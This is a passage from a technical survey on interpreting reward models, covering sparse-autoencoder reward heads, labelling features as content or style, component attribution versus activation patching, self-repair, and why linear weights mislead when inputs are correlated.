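Zhang and colleagues remove the error term by changing the reward model. In their design, SARM, the head multiplies the SAE's activations directly:

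$$r = \sum_i w_i f_i$$

The decoder plays no part in the score, so there is nothing to rebuild and the sum is exact.

For the largest version, they trained an SAE on hidden states from the middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using about a billion tokens of web text. They kept only the hidden state at the last token of each sentence, hoping the features would describe whole sentences rather than single words. The settings work out to 65,536 features, with 192 active at a time. They then removed the layers above the middle, froze the encoder, and trained the remaining layers and the head on about 80,000 preference pairs from Skywork.

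Afterwards they ran the model on the texts in RM-Bench, collected passages that activated each feature, and had GPT-4o describe what the passages had in common. These are some of the features they display:

| Description | Weight in the head |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | $+8.01 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| General advice | $+7.63 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Ethical considerations | $+7.06 \times 10^{-4}$ |
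| Guidance and support | $+3.60 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Violence and crime | $-5.76 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Derogatory and offensive | $-8.28 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Harmful actions and advice | $-8.77 \times 10^{-4}$ |

The weights have the signs one would hope for, but their sizes are hard to interpret without the activations. A weight of $8.01 \times 10^{-4}$ adds 0.08 to the score if the activation is 100 and 0.0008 if it is 1.

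Most of the displayed features represent content, but they are a small selection from tens of thousands, so they are weak evidence of the balance between content and style in the whole model. Fein and colleagues found that the strong reward models they tested were biased towards the styles of particular language models. SARM learns from preference pairs in the usual way, so nothing in its training would obviously prevent such biases.

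SARM's largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, compared with 71.8 for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model and 72.3 for GPT-4.1 acting as a judge. So the design doesn't seem to reduce accuracy, but a good score isn't evidence that the features mean what their descriptions suggest. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell only to 68.4, still above ArmoRM's 66.5. The layers below can adapt during reward training, and they can evidently send useful information through units that initially had no meaning. For the same reason, a feature in the finished SARM may not mean what it meant when the SAE was trained, so it is important that the descriptions come from the finished model.

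### The weight-scaling test

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether changing a weight changes the model's preferences in the expected way. They chose the feature most strongly associated with safe responses in RM-Bench, multiplied its weight by a constant, and rescored the responses in RewardBench 2. Scores rose for the chosen responses to safety prompts but barely changed for all other responses, including the rejected responses to the same prompts. The researchers conclude that the features are "causally controllable".

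Much of this result was guaranteed. If $c$ is the constant, the change in score is

$$\Delta r = (c - 1)\, w_i f_i$$

A positive weight and a $c$ above 1 must raise the score wherever the feature is active and can't affect it anywhere else. The test does show that the feature is active mainly in good responses to safety prompts. That is useful, especially for adjusting the model, but the activations alone would have shown it.

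The test doesn't show which property of the text activates the feature. A feature that responds to the stock wording of refusals could pass as easily as one that responds to the refusal itself. To tell these apart, someone would have to reword the refusals and see whether the activation changed.

### Calculating a style share

Once the features are labelled, a reader may want to know what percentage of the head is style. Suppose a head has only four features, and two responses to the same prompt differ in them as follows. The numbers are invented.

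| Feature | Type | Weight | Difference in activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Content | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Safe advice | Content | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Markdown | Style | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Filler phrases | Style | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

One answer uses the absolute values of the weights, and another uses the absolute values of the contributions:

$$\frac{0.3 + 0.4}{0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4} = 35\%, \qquad \frac{0.6 + 0.2}{0.4 + 0 + 0.6 + 0.2} = 67\%$$

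Style has 35% of the weight but, ignoring signs, 67% of the contribution, mainly because the two responses differ so much in Markdown. With signs included, style adds $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$ to a total gap of 0.8, or 50%. The 35% describes the head, the 67% describes how much of the activity in this comparison involves style in either direction, and the 50% is style's net effect on this gap.

The share of weight also depends on how finely the SAE divides properties into features. Suppose a larger SAE splits Markdown into "headings" and "bullet points", each with a weight of 0.3, and the activation difference of 2.0 splits into 1.2 and 0.8. Every score stays the same, and so does the 67%. But style's share of the weight rises from 35% to $1.0/2.3 = 43\%$ because the same property now counts twice. Contributions don't have this problem when a feature splits cleanly, but describing more than one comparison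 requires averaging them over many pairs.

None of the three percentages measures reliance, because adding Markdown might also change the activation of "correct answer", as it did in the earlier toy model.

### Who decides that a feature is style

All these percentages depend on the labels. If someone described the Markdown feature as "organises the answer into steps" and counted it as content, style's share of the contribution would drop from 67% to 17%.

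A language model usually writes a feature's description from passages that activate the feature, and some of SARM's descriptions fit their passages loosely. One of the three passages shown for "ethical considerations" is a polite closing line that invites further questions, and much the same line appears under "guidance and support". Two of the three passages for "calculations and programming" end with a boxed answer, a formatting convention in mathematical writing. So part of the weight that seems to reward ethics may reward politeness, and part of the weight on calculation may reward boxed answers. An SAE feature can also combine properties that tend to occur together, in which case a label that names only one of them would not be quite right.

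*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) checked labels of this kind by having people and GPT-4o rate 500 randomly chosen SAE features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety. The ratings were identical for over 80% of the features and never differed by more than 2. This is good agreement, but both were judging the same passages, so it doesn't show what causes a feature to activate. It is also easier to judge whether a passage has to do with safety than whether a feature is style. The rewrite test requires pairs of texts that say the same thing in different ways, so passages where the feature is active aren't enough on their own.

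### How much nameable features explain

Even with perfect labels, the features that people can name might miss most of what drives preferences. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much these features capture in seven preference datasets. The paper analysed the data rather than a reward model's head, but a head learns from data like this, so the result gives a rough idea of what to expect.

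For each pair of responses, the researchers converted both texts to embeddings (vectors that summarise a text's meaning) and subtracted one from the other. They trained a small SAE on the differences, with 32 features per dataset and about four active for any pair. GPT-5 described each feature after seeing five pairs in which it was strongly active. A smaller model used this description to judge which response in each of 300 other pairs had more of the property, and the researchers kept the feature only if these judgements correlated significantly with its activation. This bar is fairly low, since a correlation of about 0.18 would be enough with 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features.

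They then used the features to predict which response the annotator preferred. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The sparse features, only four of which are active per pair, averaged 0.672, against 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. By their calculation, the sparse features achieve 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84% of the full embeddings' improvement.

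The active features also fit the annotators' own reasons reasonably well. In one dataset, some annotators had explained their preferences, and 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for random inactive features.

The features cover both content and style. In data from LMArena, a website where users choose between two chatbot responses, using Markdown raises a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing a request lowers it by 31 points. On Reddit, informal language or slang raises it by 7 points. These figures control for the difference in length. Without that control, features that track length also appear as preferences, so a feature's estimated effect depends on what else is in the regression, even when the feature is named correctly.

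The 67% figure probably doesn't apply to prompts where correctness matters. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, because correctness might dominate those preferences and text embeddings are unlikely to capture it. This was sensible for studying subjective preferences, but it removes the most important content feature. A style share calculated from the remaining prompts would be too high for a reward model that also scores maths. No named feature accounts for a third of the reward model's advantage, so that third can't be classified as content or style.

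### Choosing features by how often they are active

Labelling tens of thousands of features takes a lot of work, so researchers usually pick a few hundred first. Most select features by how much their activity differs between chosen and rejected responses, rather than by their weight in the head.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to build small reward models on top of ordinary chatbots. Using public SAEs, the researchers counted how often each feature was active in preferred and dispreferred responses. They kept the 128 features most skewed toward preferred responses and the 128 most skewed toward dispreferred ones. They then took the dot product of the chatbot's hidden state with each feature's decoder direction and passed the 256 results to a small neural network that outputs the score. Because this network has a hidden layer of 512 units, no feature has a single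 weight, even though the inputs have names.

They also tried other inputs to the network, with these accuracies on three preference datasets:

| Input | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| SAE activations | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |

Random directions do almost as well as the selected ones, and on SafeRLHF they do better than the SAE's own activations. A few hundred random projections apparently preserve most of what a small network needs to predict these preferences. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the selected directions stand for the concepts they are named after. Chatbots trained with the help of the selected directions did better than chatbots trained with a model that used the whole hidden state, but only by about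 a point, and the comparison didn't include random directions.

The researchers say that four of the top ten features for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, relate directly to judging whether a statement is correct. Their descriptions are "Concluding or summarizing statements", "Negation or disagreement", "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling" and "WRONG, untrue remarks". Only the last is clearly about correctness. True answers in TruthfulQA often deny the misconception, so a negation feature could separate true answers from false ones in this dataset without tracking truth in other datasets.

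SAFER, the method of Shi and colleagues, looks for safety features inside a reward model. If $h_i^+$ is the total activation of feature $i$ over all chosen responses and $h_i^-$ its total over rejected ones, the feature's score is

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all features. This constant keeps rarely active features from scoring high by chance. With $C = 20$, a feature with totals of 90 and 10 scores $80/120 = 0.67$. One with totals of 0.9 and 0.1 has the same ratio but scores only 0.04.

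The top-ranked feature in their reward model has a score of 0.59, and GPT-4o describes it as content that promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory themes. By the formula, a positive score means the feature is more active in the chosen responses, which should be the safe ones. The feature may also respond to refusals that mention the harmful request, or 0.59 may be an absolute value.

This score doesn't use the head vector. A feature can differ sharply between chosen and rejected responses and still have a weight near zero if the reward model uses another feature to tell them apart. Shi and colleagues tested their features by changing the training data. They computed a safety score for each preference pair from 32 selected features, reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, and trained new reward models. Safety performance dropped substantially, while chat performance hardly changed.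 This is good evidence that the features can identify the pairs from which a reward model learns about safety, but weaker evidence about how the original reward model calculated its scores.

How they selected the 32 features also limits what the method can show about style. They ranked the features by $|s_i|$, then kept only those that GPT-4o rated 5 out of 5 for relevance to safety, to remove features that separate chosen from rejected responses for unrelated reasons. If safe responses in the data tended to be longer or more formal, the features for length and formality would rank high and then be removed. Removing them is right for finding safety features, but anyone measuring style would need to keep them.

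## Tracing the score back to layers

Concept directions and sparse features divide the final hidden state by meaning. Researchers can also divide it by the layer that each part came from, which requires no labels. If some layers raised the score for correct answers and others raised it for Markdown, content and style would be easy to tell apart.

### Component attribution

A transformer builds its hidden state by addition. It starts with a vector for the token itself, the embedding. Each layer then adds two more vectors. One comes from its attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other from its MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. The running total is the residual stream. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model and ArmoRM both have 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, so the final hidden state is a sum of 65 vectors:

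$$h = h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{31} \big(\text{attn}_\ell + \text{mlp}_\ell\big)$$

Multiplying by $w$ splits the score in the same way:

$$r = w \cdot h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{31} \big(w \cdot \text{attn}_\ell + w \cdot \text{mlp}_\ell\big) + b$$

Each term is one component's contribution to the score. Subtracting one response's terms from another's gives each component's contribution to the difference between their scores. Nadaf calls this component attribution. It adapts direct logit attribution, an older method for language models that uses the output weights for one vocabulary token in place of $w$. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes the older method as a measure of each component's direct effect on the output.

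The formula leaves out the final normalisation step, with its divisor $s$ and its learned gain for each coordinate. If $g$ is the vector of gains, $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and $c$ runs over the 65 vectors, the score in a Llama model is

$$r = \frac{1}{s}\sum_c (g \odot w) \cdot c + b, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}$$

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, derive the equivalent formula for language models and note that it is linear only while $s$ stays fixed. The split is therefore exact for a response the model has already scored, but it doesn't exactly predict the effect of changing a component's output, because $s$ would change too.

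Normalisation also complicates comparisons between responses. Suppose a component's output gives $(g \odot w) \cdot c = 10$ for both responses, but $s$ is 2 for the first and 2.5 for the second. The component then contributes 5 to the first score and 4 to the second. The gap of 1 comes from whatever made the second hidden state larger.

Nadaf's library leaves out both $s$ and $g$ when it multiplies components by $w$. Nadaf writes that the contributions plus the bias should match the model's score to floating-point precision, which can't be true in general without the normalisation. Leaving out $s$ doesn't change the ranking of components within one response, but leaving out $g$ can. The shortcut is common in work on language models too, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) still uses it.

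### Where in the network a preference appears

Adding up the contributions layer by layer gives a running score. Nadaf calls this the Reward Lens, after the logit lens, which turns a language model's intermediate states into predictions of the next token. After layer $\ell$, the gap between the preferred and the rejected response is

$$\Delta_\ell = w \cdot \big(h_\ell^{\text{pref}} - h_\ell^{\text{rej}}\big)$$

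The "crystallisation depth" is the first layer at which this gap reaches half its final value, expressed as a fraction of the network's depth. Nadaf measured it on about 695 RewardBench pairs per model, 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across pairs, and the average size of the final gap.

| Pairs | Skywork, depth | Skywork, final gap | ArmoRM, depth | ArmoRM, final gap |
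|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

In Skywork's model, the gap typically reaches half its final size only around the 29th of the 32 layers, for every kind of pair. ArmoRM reaches that point earlier, and the layer varies much more. Nadaf attributes this to ArmoRM's many attributes and prompt-dependent weights. But the library's $w$ for ArmoRM is an averaged stand-in, so the final gap it gives isn't ArmoRM's actual gap. The computed gap is also very small for correctness, and when the final gap is near zero, a small fluctuation in an early layer can cross the halfway mark. This would produce the low average depth and the large spread.

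The lens shows the layer at which a preference lines up with $w$, which may be many layers after the model computes it. Suppose layer 10 computes whether a proof contains an error and stores the result in a direction orthogonal to $w$. If the last MLP then uses this result to subtract 5 from the score, the lens won't show the error's effect until the final layer.

Nadaf also compared the two models' curves on three pairs, one each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and found correlations of 0.81 to 0.85. These correlations aren't strong evidence that the models form preferences in similar ways, because any two curves that start near zero and rise will correlate. A straight line and a parabola over the same range, for example, have a correlation of 0.97.

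Component attribution gives a similar result. The last MLP was among the ten largest contributors to the score in at least 192 of 200 pairs, for both models and for helpfulness, safety and correctness. A component picked at random would be in the top ten for about 31 pairs. In Skywork's model, the next two most frequent components were also late MLPs, each in the top ten for at least 186 pairs. ArmoRM's top components were more scattered. Its second most frequent component was in the top ten for 139 to 152 pairs, and for safety that component was the MLP in layer 12.

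These results don't independently confirm the crystallisation depths. The lens value changes from one layer to the next by exactly the sum of that layer's attention and MLP contributions, so a gap that appears late and large contributions from late layers are largely the same finding.

### Attribution against patching

Activation patching tests a component by changing its output. Nadaf ran each model on both responses in a pair and saved every component's output. Nadaf then reran the preferred response, replacing one component's output with its output for the rejected response, and recorded the change in score. Repeating this for all 64 attention and MLP components took about half an hour per pair.

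Nadaf then ranked the components by the size of their contribution and by the size of their patching effect, and compared the rankings using Spearman correlation:

| Pair | Skywork | p-value | ArmoRM | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | 0.0002 | −0.282 | 0.024 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.042 | +0.125 | 0.325 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.598 | +0.075 | 0.556 |
| Average | −0.256 | | −0.027 | |

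If attribution predicted the effect of patching, these numbers would be close to 1. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the two methods don't share a single component in their top three:

| Rank | By attribution | By patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP, layer 31 (5.60) | MLP, layer 0 (30.31) |
| 2 | MLP, layer 30 (1.90) | MLP, layer 1 (11.53) |
| 3 | MLP, layer 29 (0.91) | Attention, layer 0 (6.09) |

The late MLPs that ranked highest in attribution had patching effects near zero. On the correctness pair, the largest patching effects came from attention in layers 11, 9 and 14. Nadaf concludes that attribution is useful for exploration but can't replace patching for causal claims.

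The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. McGrath and colleagues define the direct effect of changing a component as the change in the model's output when every other component's output is held fixed. The total effect also includes the responses of later components. Attribution measures direct effects, as long as $s$ is held fixed, and patching measures total effects. In the example of the faulty proof, layer 10 has no direct effect on the score but a total effect of −5. Attribution would assign the entire effect to the last MLP, although that MLP only passed on what layer 10 had detected.

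Depth alone could therefore make the correlation negative. Early components have many later layers to influence but contribute little directly, while late components contribute more directly but have few layers left to influence. McGrath and colleagues found this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, where early layers had large total effects and almost no direct ones. The two rankings would then be opposed even if, among components at similar depths, the larger contributors also mattered more. Controlling for depth would show whether they do.

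### Self-repair

A component can also have a large direct effect but a small total effect, if later layers compensate when it is removed. McGrath and colleagues measured how common this is in their language model with 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt, then recalculated every later layer's contribution to the score of the model's top answer. Often another attention layer slightly later in the model increased its contribution. Late MLPs, which had been lowering the top answer's score, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score.

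Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing when they removed single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They measured self-repair as the difference between the expected and actual drop in output. If a head contributes 0.5 to an output and removing it lowers the output by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the output rose when they removed a head that had been raising it. So no standard correction can turn a direct effect into a total effect.

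Some of this repair happens without any later layer doing anything. Removing a component usually makes the hidden state smaller, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda derive the size of this effect. In terms of a reward model, let $r$ be the score without its bias, $s$ and $s'$ the normalisation factors before and after the removal, and $\Delta c$ the change in the component's own contribution:

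$$\Delta r = \Big(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\Big) r + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta c$$

Suppose the score is 15, the component contributed 0.5, and removing it makes $s/s'$ equal to 1.02. The score changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$, less than half the expected loss of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that in language models normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they call this figure rough. For a reward model, the sign of the score also matters. If the score were −15, the same removal would lower it by 0.81, so normalisation would increase the loss.

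Later layers can also undo what earlier ones add, which makes attribution misleading even when no component has been removed. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) shows this in a four-layer language model, where some components clear directions that earlier ones had written to. Suppose an early component adds 1.0 to the score and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response. Attribution lists contributions of 1.0 and −0.7, but removing the early component also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3.

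Reward models start out as language models, so they probably do some of this too. Nadaf's experiment can't confirm it because it records only the final score after each patch. Rerunning the attribution after every patch, as McGrath and colleagues did, would show which components had changed their contributions.

### Problems with the patching experiment

Nadaf argues that late MLPs have small patching effects because parallel paths compensate for them. Compensation can't explain the result for the last MLP, because no layers come after it. If its contribution to the gap is 5.60, replacing its output should change the score by about that much, apart from the effect of normalisation. In the Chinchilla model, direct and total effects disagreed in most layers but agreed in the late ones, as one would expect.

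The likely reason is how the library handles responses of different lengths. It copies the saved activations position by position, up to the length of the shorter text. If the preferred response is longer, its final token keeps its original activation. The head uses only that token, and no attention step after the last MLP can carry information there from other positions. Patching the last MLP therefore has exactly zero effect, however important that layer is. If the preferred response is shorter, its final token gets an activation from the middle of the rejected response, where the MLP may have been doing something different. Only pairs of equal length avoid both problems. Nadaf doesn't give the lengths of the pairs, so it isn't certain that this happened, but it would produce an effect near zero.

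At the start of the network, the effects look too large. Replacing every component's output would turn the preferred response's score into the rejected one's, so the change would equal the gap between the two scores. That gap averages 6.4 on Skywork's helpfulness pairs. Replacing the first MLP's output alone changed the score by 30.31, almost five times as much. The patch probably put the model into a state that neither response would produce, though this pair may instead have had an unusually large gap.

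The output of the first MLP depends mostly on which token is at each position. Swapping that output at every position in the response largely replaces the text that later layers work with, but the original embeddings remain in the residual stream, so those layers get a mixture of two unrelated texts. A large drop in score shows that the score depends on what the response says, which was already clear. It doesn't show that the first MLP evaluates helpfulness, or even that it is more involved in helpfulness than in formatting.

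The experiment also used only one pair per quality for each model, and none for verbosity. The p-values treat the 64 components as a sample, so they don't measure how much the correlations would vary from pair to pair. On ArmoRM's correctness pair, the Pearson correlation is 0.42 but the Spearman correlation is only 0.125, and Nadaf attributes such differences to single extreme components. Work on language models provides good support for the general conclusion that contributions aren't causal effects, but the correlations of −0.256 and −0.027 are weak evidence of how much the two differ in reward models.

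### Activations that no text produces

Patching also has a more general weakness that better-matched pairs would not remove. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that combining parts of two natural activations can easily produce an unnatural one. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. They prove that this can happen for almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. They also found unnatural activations in real language models when they tested three common methods: adding an average difference between two groups, reconstructing activations with an SAE, and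 swapping learned subspaces.

An unnatural activation can produce the expected answer through a pathway the network never normally uses. Grant and colleagues built a network with three hidden units that gives a positive score for class A and zero for class B. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B activation makes its score positive, as expected. But in one of the two cases, the whole score comes from a unit that is inactive for every natural input of either class, so the result doesn't show how the network recognises class A.

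An unnatural activation is harmless if the change lies in a direction that the rest of the network ignores, because the output stays the same. The last layer of a reward model is therefore the safest place to patch, since only the normalisation step and one direction out of 4,096 still affect the score. The first layer is the riskiest because a strange input there can affect every later layer, and Nadaf's largest effect on the helpfulness pair occurred there.

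Nadaf's library includes a check based on this work, though the experiment above used the ordinary patcher. The check fits a normal distribution to a component's natural activations, then flags any patched activation whose Mahalanobis distance (distance from the mean, adjusted for how much each direction varies) is more than 2. That threshold is too low for activations with many dimensions. In one dimension, about 95% of natural values are within 2 standard deviations of the mean, but the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of dimensions and is about 64 with 4,096 dimensions. The check would therefore flag practically every natural activation as well. The library then labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if its effect is at least 10% of the original gap, so nearly every component that matters would get that label.

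Rushing and Nanda suggest simpler precautions, such as keeping the normalisation factor fixed during a patch and not replacing outputs with zeros, because zeroing changes the size of the hidden state the most.

### Whether layers can separate style from content

Even with better patching, a layer may not be the right unit for separating style from content. Nadaf listed the ten components with the largest contributions for each of four qualities (helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity) and compared the lists using Jaccard overlap, the number of components on both lists divided by the number on either. For Skywork's model, the overlap between any two lists was between 0.82 and 1.00, which means they shared nine or ten components. For ArmoRM, it was between 0.43 and 0.67, or six to eight shared components. Two random lists would share one or two.

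So in Skywork's model, knowing that a contribution came from the last MLP barely helps us tell whether it relates to correctness or verbosity. The model may still treat the two differently. The last MLP adds a vector with 4,096 entries, which could contain one part for correctness and another for verbosity, but attribution multiplies the whole vector by $w$ and returns a single number.

The test pairs also make the overlap hard to interpret. Two responses in a correctness pair probably differ in length, tone and formatting too, so all four groups may partly measure the same mixture of properties. If late MLPs contribute most to nearly every score gap, the lists will also overlap whatever property the pairs are meant to test.

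Nadaf takes ArmoRM's lower overlap as a sign that different components handle different qualities. But apart from the last MLP, ArmoRM's top ten varies a lot even among pairs for the same quality, so the lists would differ between qualities even without any specialisation. Splitting the 200 correctness pairs in half and comparing the top tens of the two halves would give a baseline. If the halves overlapped by only 0.6, an overlap of 0.5 between correctness and safety would be weak evidence of specialisation.

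Dividing the network more finely doesn't obviously solve the problem. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied individual neurons, the units inside each layer. They trained 54 small reward models, based on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, to prefer helpful responses, harmless responses or both. For each single-purpose model, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on that model's kind of data. The helpfulness and harmlessness neurons overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random selections with the same number of neurons per layer.

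They then set groups of these neurons to zero in the models trained for both purposes:

| Neurons removed | Change in accuracy, harmlessness tasks | Change in accuracy, helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Harmlessness only | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Helpfulness only | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

The shared neurons matter most, though with an overlap of 50% there are also about twice as many of them as in either of the other groups. Removing the harmlessness group barely affected harmlessness or helpfulness. If the two purposes had separate neurons, removing that group should have reduced harmlessness without affecting helpfulness.

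Tanwar and Atanasova also replaced the shared neurons' activations with those from the helpful model, and separately with those from the harmless model. They scored each task +1 if both replacements moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons, so the same neurons seem to have conflicting effects in the two models. On helpfulness tasks, both averages were close to zero. The −0.50 calls for some caution because activations transplanted from a different model may be even less natural than those from a different response. The experiment also tested helpfulness and harmlessness rather than content and style, but it shows that two qualities a developer would like to keep separate can depend heavily on the same neurons.

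An attention head's contribution to the score can be divided by token, because the head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions. *Summing Up the Facts* does this for language models, and the same calculation would give each Markdown asterisk in a response its own share of the reward. By the later layers, however, the vector at an asterisk's position can also contain information about the words around it, so its share may not reflect formatting. The method also applies only to attention. In Skywork's model, the largest contributions come from MLPs at the final token, which can't be split this way.

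Working with directions in the hidden state has been more successful than working with layers. Fein and colleagues used linear probes, which estimate a property's direction from examples, to reduce biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer in the reward models they tested. The method did not work for sycophancy or for the preference for particular language models' styles.

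## Why correlated inputs make weights misleading

Linear probes and output heads are both weight vectors that extract one number from many correlated ones. Neuroscientists have used such models to infer what a person was seeing or about to do from recordings of brain activity. They often mapped the weights onto the brain and assumed that the largest ones marked the regions involved. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed that a recording site can get a large weight even if its activity is unrelated to the mental process being studied, and that a site whose activity does reflect the process can get a small one.

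### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector a filter, because it lets a signal through and blocks everything else. They contrast it with the activation pattern, which gives the strength of the signal in each input. To find the pattern, write each input as a multiple of the score plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the score. With averages subtracted and $r = w \cdot x$,

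$$x = a\,r + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{Cov}(\varepsilon, r) = 0$$

Now take the covariance of both sides with $r$. The remainder drops out, which leaves $\text{Cov}(x, r) = a\,\text{Var}(r)$. Since $r$ is $w \cdot x$, the left side equals $\text{Cov}(x)\,w$, so

$$a = \frac{\text{Cov}(x)\,w}{\text{Var}(w \cdot x)}$$

Each entry of $a$ is the slope from regressing one input on the score. Therefore $w \cdot a = 1$, which is a handy check on the arithmetic.

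The filter and the pattern are guaranteed to point in the same direction only if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The same condition is needed to guarantee that orthogonal heads have uncorrelated outputs. Haufe and colleagues say that inputs from real brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated. There is no reason to expect the 4,096 coordinates of a hidden state to be uncorrelated either.

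One of their examples has two inputs and two classes. The class averages differ by 3 in the first input and don't differ in the second. The noise in the two inputs has a correlation of about −0.77, so when the second input is high, the noise in the first is probably low. The best classifier uses the second input to cancel some of this noise, and gives it twice the weight of the first, with weights proportional to (1, 2). Including the second input raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the class label from 0.83 to 0.92. Its weight is larger partly because of units, since its noise is less than half as large as the first input's. The pattern is proportional to (1, 0), which correctly shows that only the first input's average differs between the classes.

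They also ran a simulation in which they knew the true pattern of the signal. They spread the signal and a stronger distractor over 64 inputs, added noise, and fitted logistic regressions to 100 such datasets. The weights had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern, while patterns calculated from the formula had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. The weights were consistently large in one corner that contained the distractor and none of the signal. A significance test would have found those weights clearly different from zero, so a significant weight doesn't show that an input contains the signal.

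The same calculation is easy to do for a reward model by scoring a batch of responses, saving the hidden states, and regressing each coordinate on the score. It makes sense to use differences between two responses to the same prompt, since only those differences affect preferences.

### Three heads that ignore style

The pattern is not a measure of reliance either, as some small examples show. Let content $c$ and style $s$ be independent, each with a variance of 1. The hidden state has two coordinates, $x_1 = c + s$ and $x_2 = s$, and the training target is $c$. The best weights are $(1, -1)$:

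$$r = (c + s) - s = c$$

Someone reading the weights would conclude that this head penalises style as strongly as it rewards content. But the second coordinate is a suppressor, like the Markdown coordinate in the earlier toy model. Its weight only cancels the style in the first, so style has no effect on the score. The pattern gets this right:

$$a = \frac{1}{1}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

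Now let the coordinates be $x_1 = c$ and $x_2 = s$, with a correlation of 0.6 because good answers in the data also tend to be well formatted. The weights are $(1, 0)$, so the score is again $c$. This time the weights are right and the pattern is misleading:

$$a = \frac{1}{1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

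The 0.6 suggests that style matters, but reformatting an answer would not change its score.

Real hidden states can easily have both problems. If the coordinates are $c + s$ and $s$, and content and style also have a correlation of 0.6, then the weights are $(1, -1)$ and the pattern is $(1.6, 0.6)$. Neither gives the right answer for style:

| Hidden state | Weight on $x_2$ | Pattern entry for $x_2$ | Change in score when only style rises by 1 |
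|---|---|---|---|
| $c + s$ and $s$, independent | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| $c$ and $s$, correlation 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| $c + s$ and $s$, correlation 0.6 | −1 | 0.6 | 0 |

The weight on $x_2$ is the change in score when $x_2$ rises by 1 and $x_1$ stays the same. This is a property of the head, but in the first and third examples, changing only the style cannot raise $x_2$ without also changing $x_1$, because more style raises both coordinates. The pattern entry is the average difference in $x_2$ between responses whose scores differ by 1. It helps describe which responses score well, but it depends on which responses are in the dataset.

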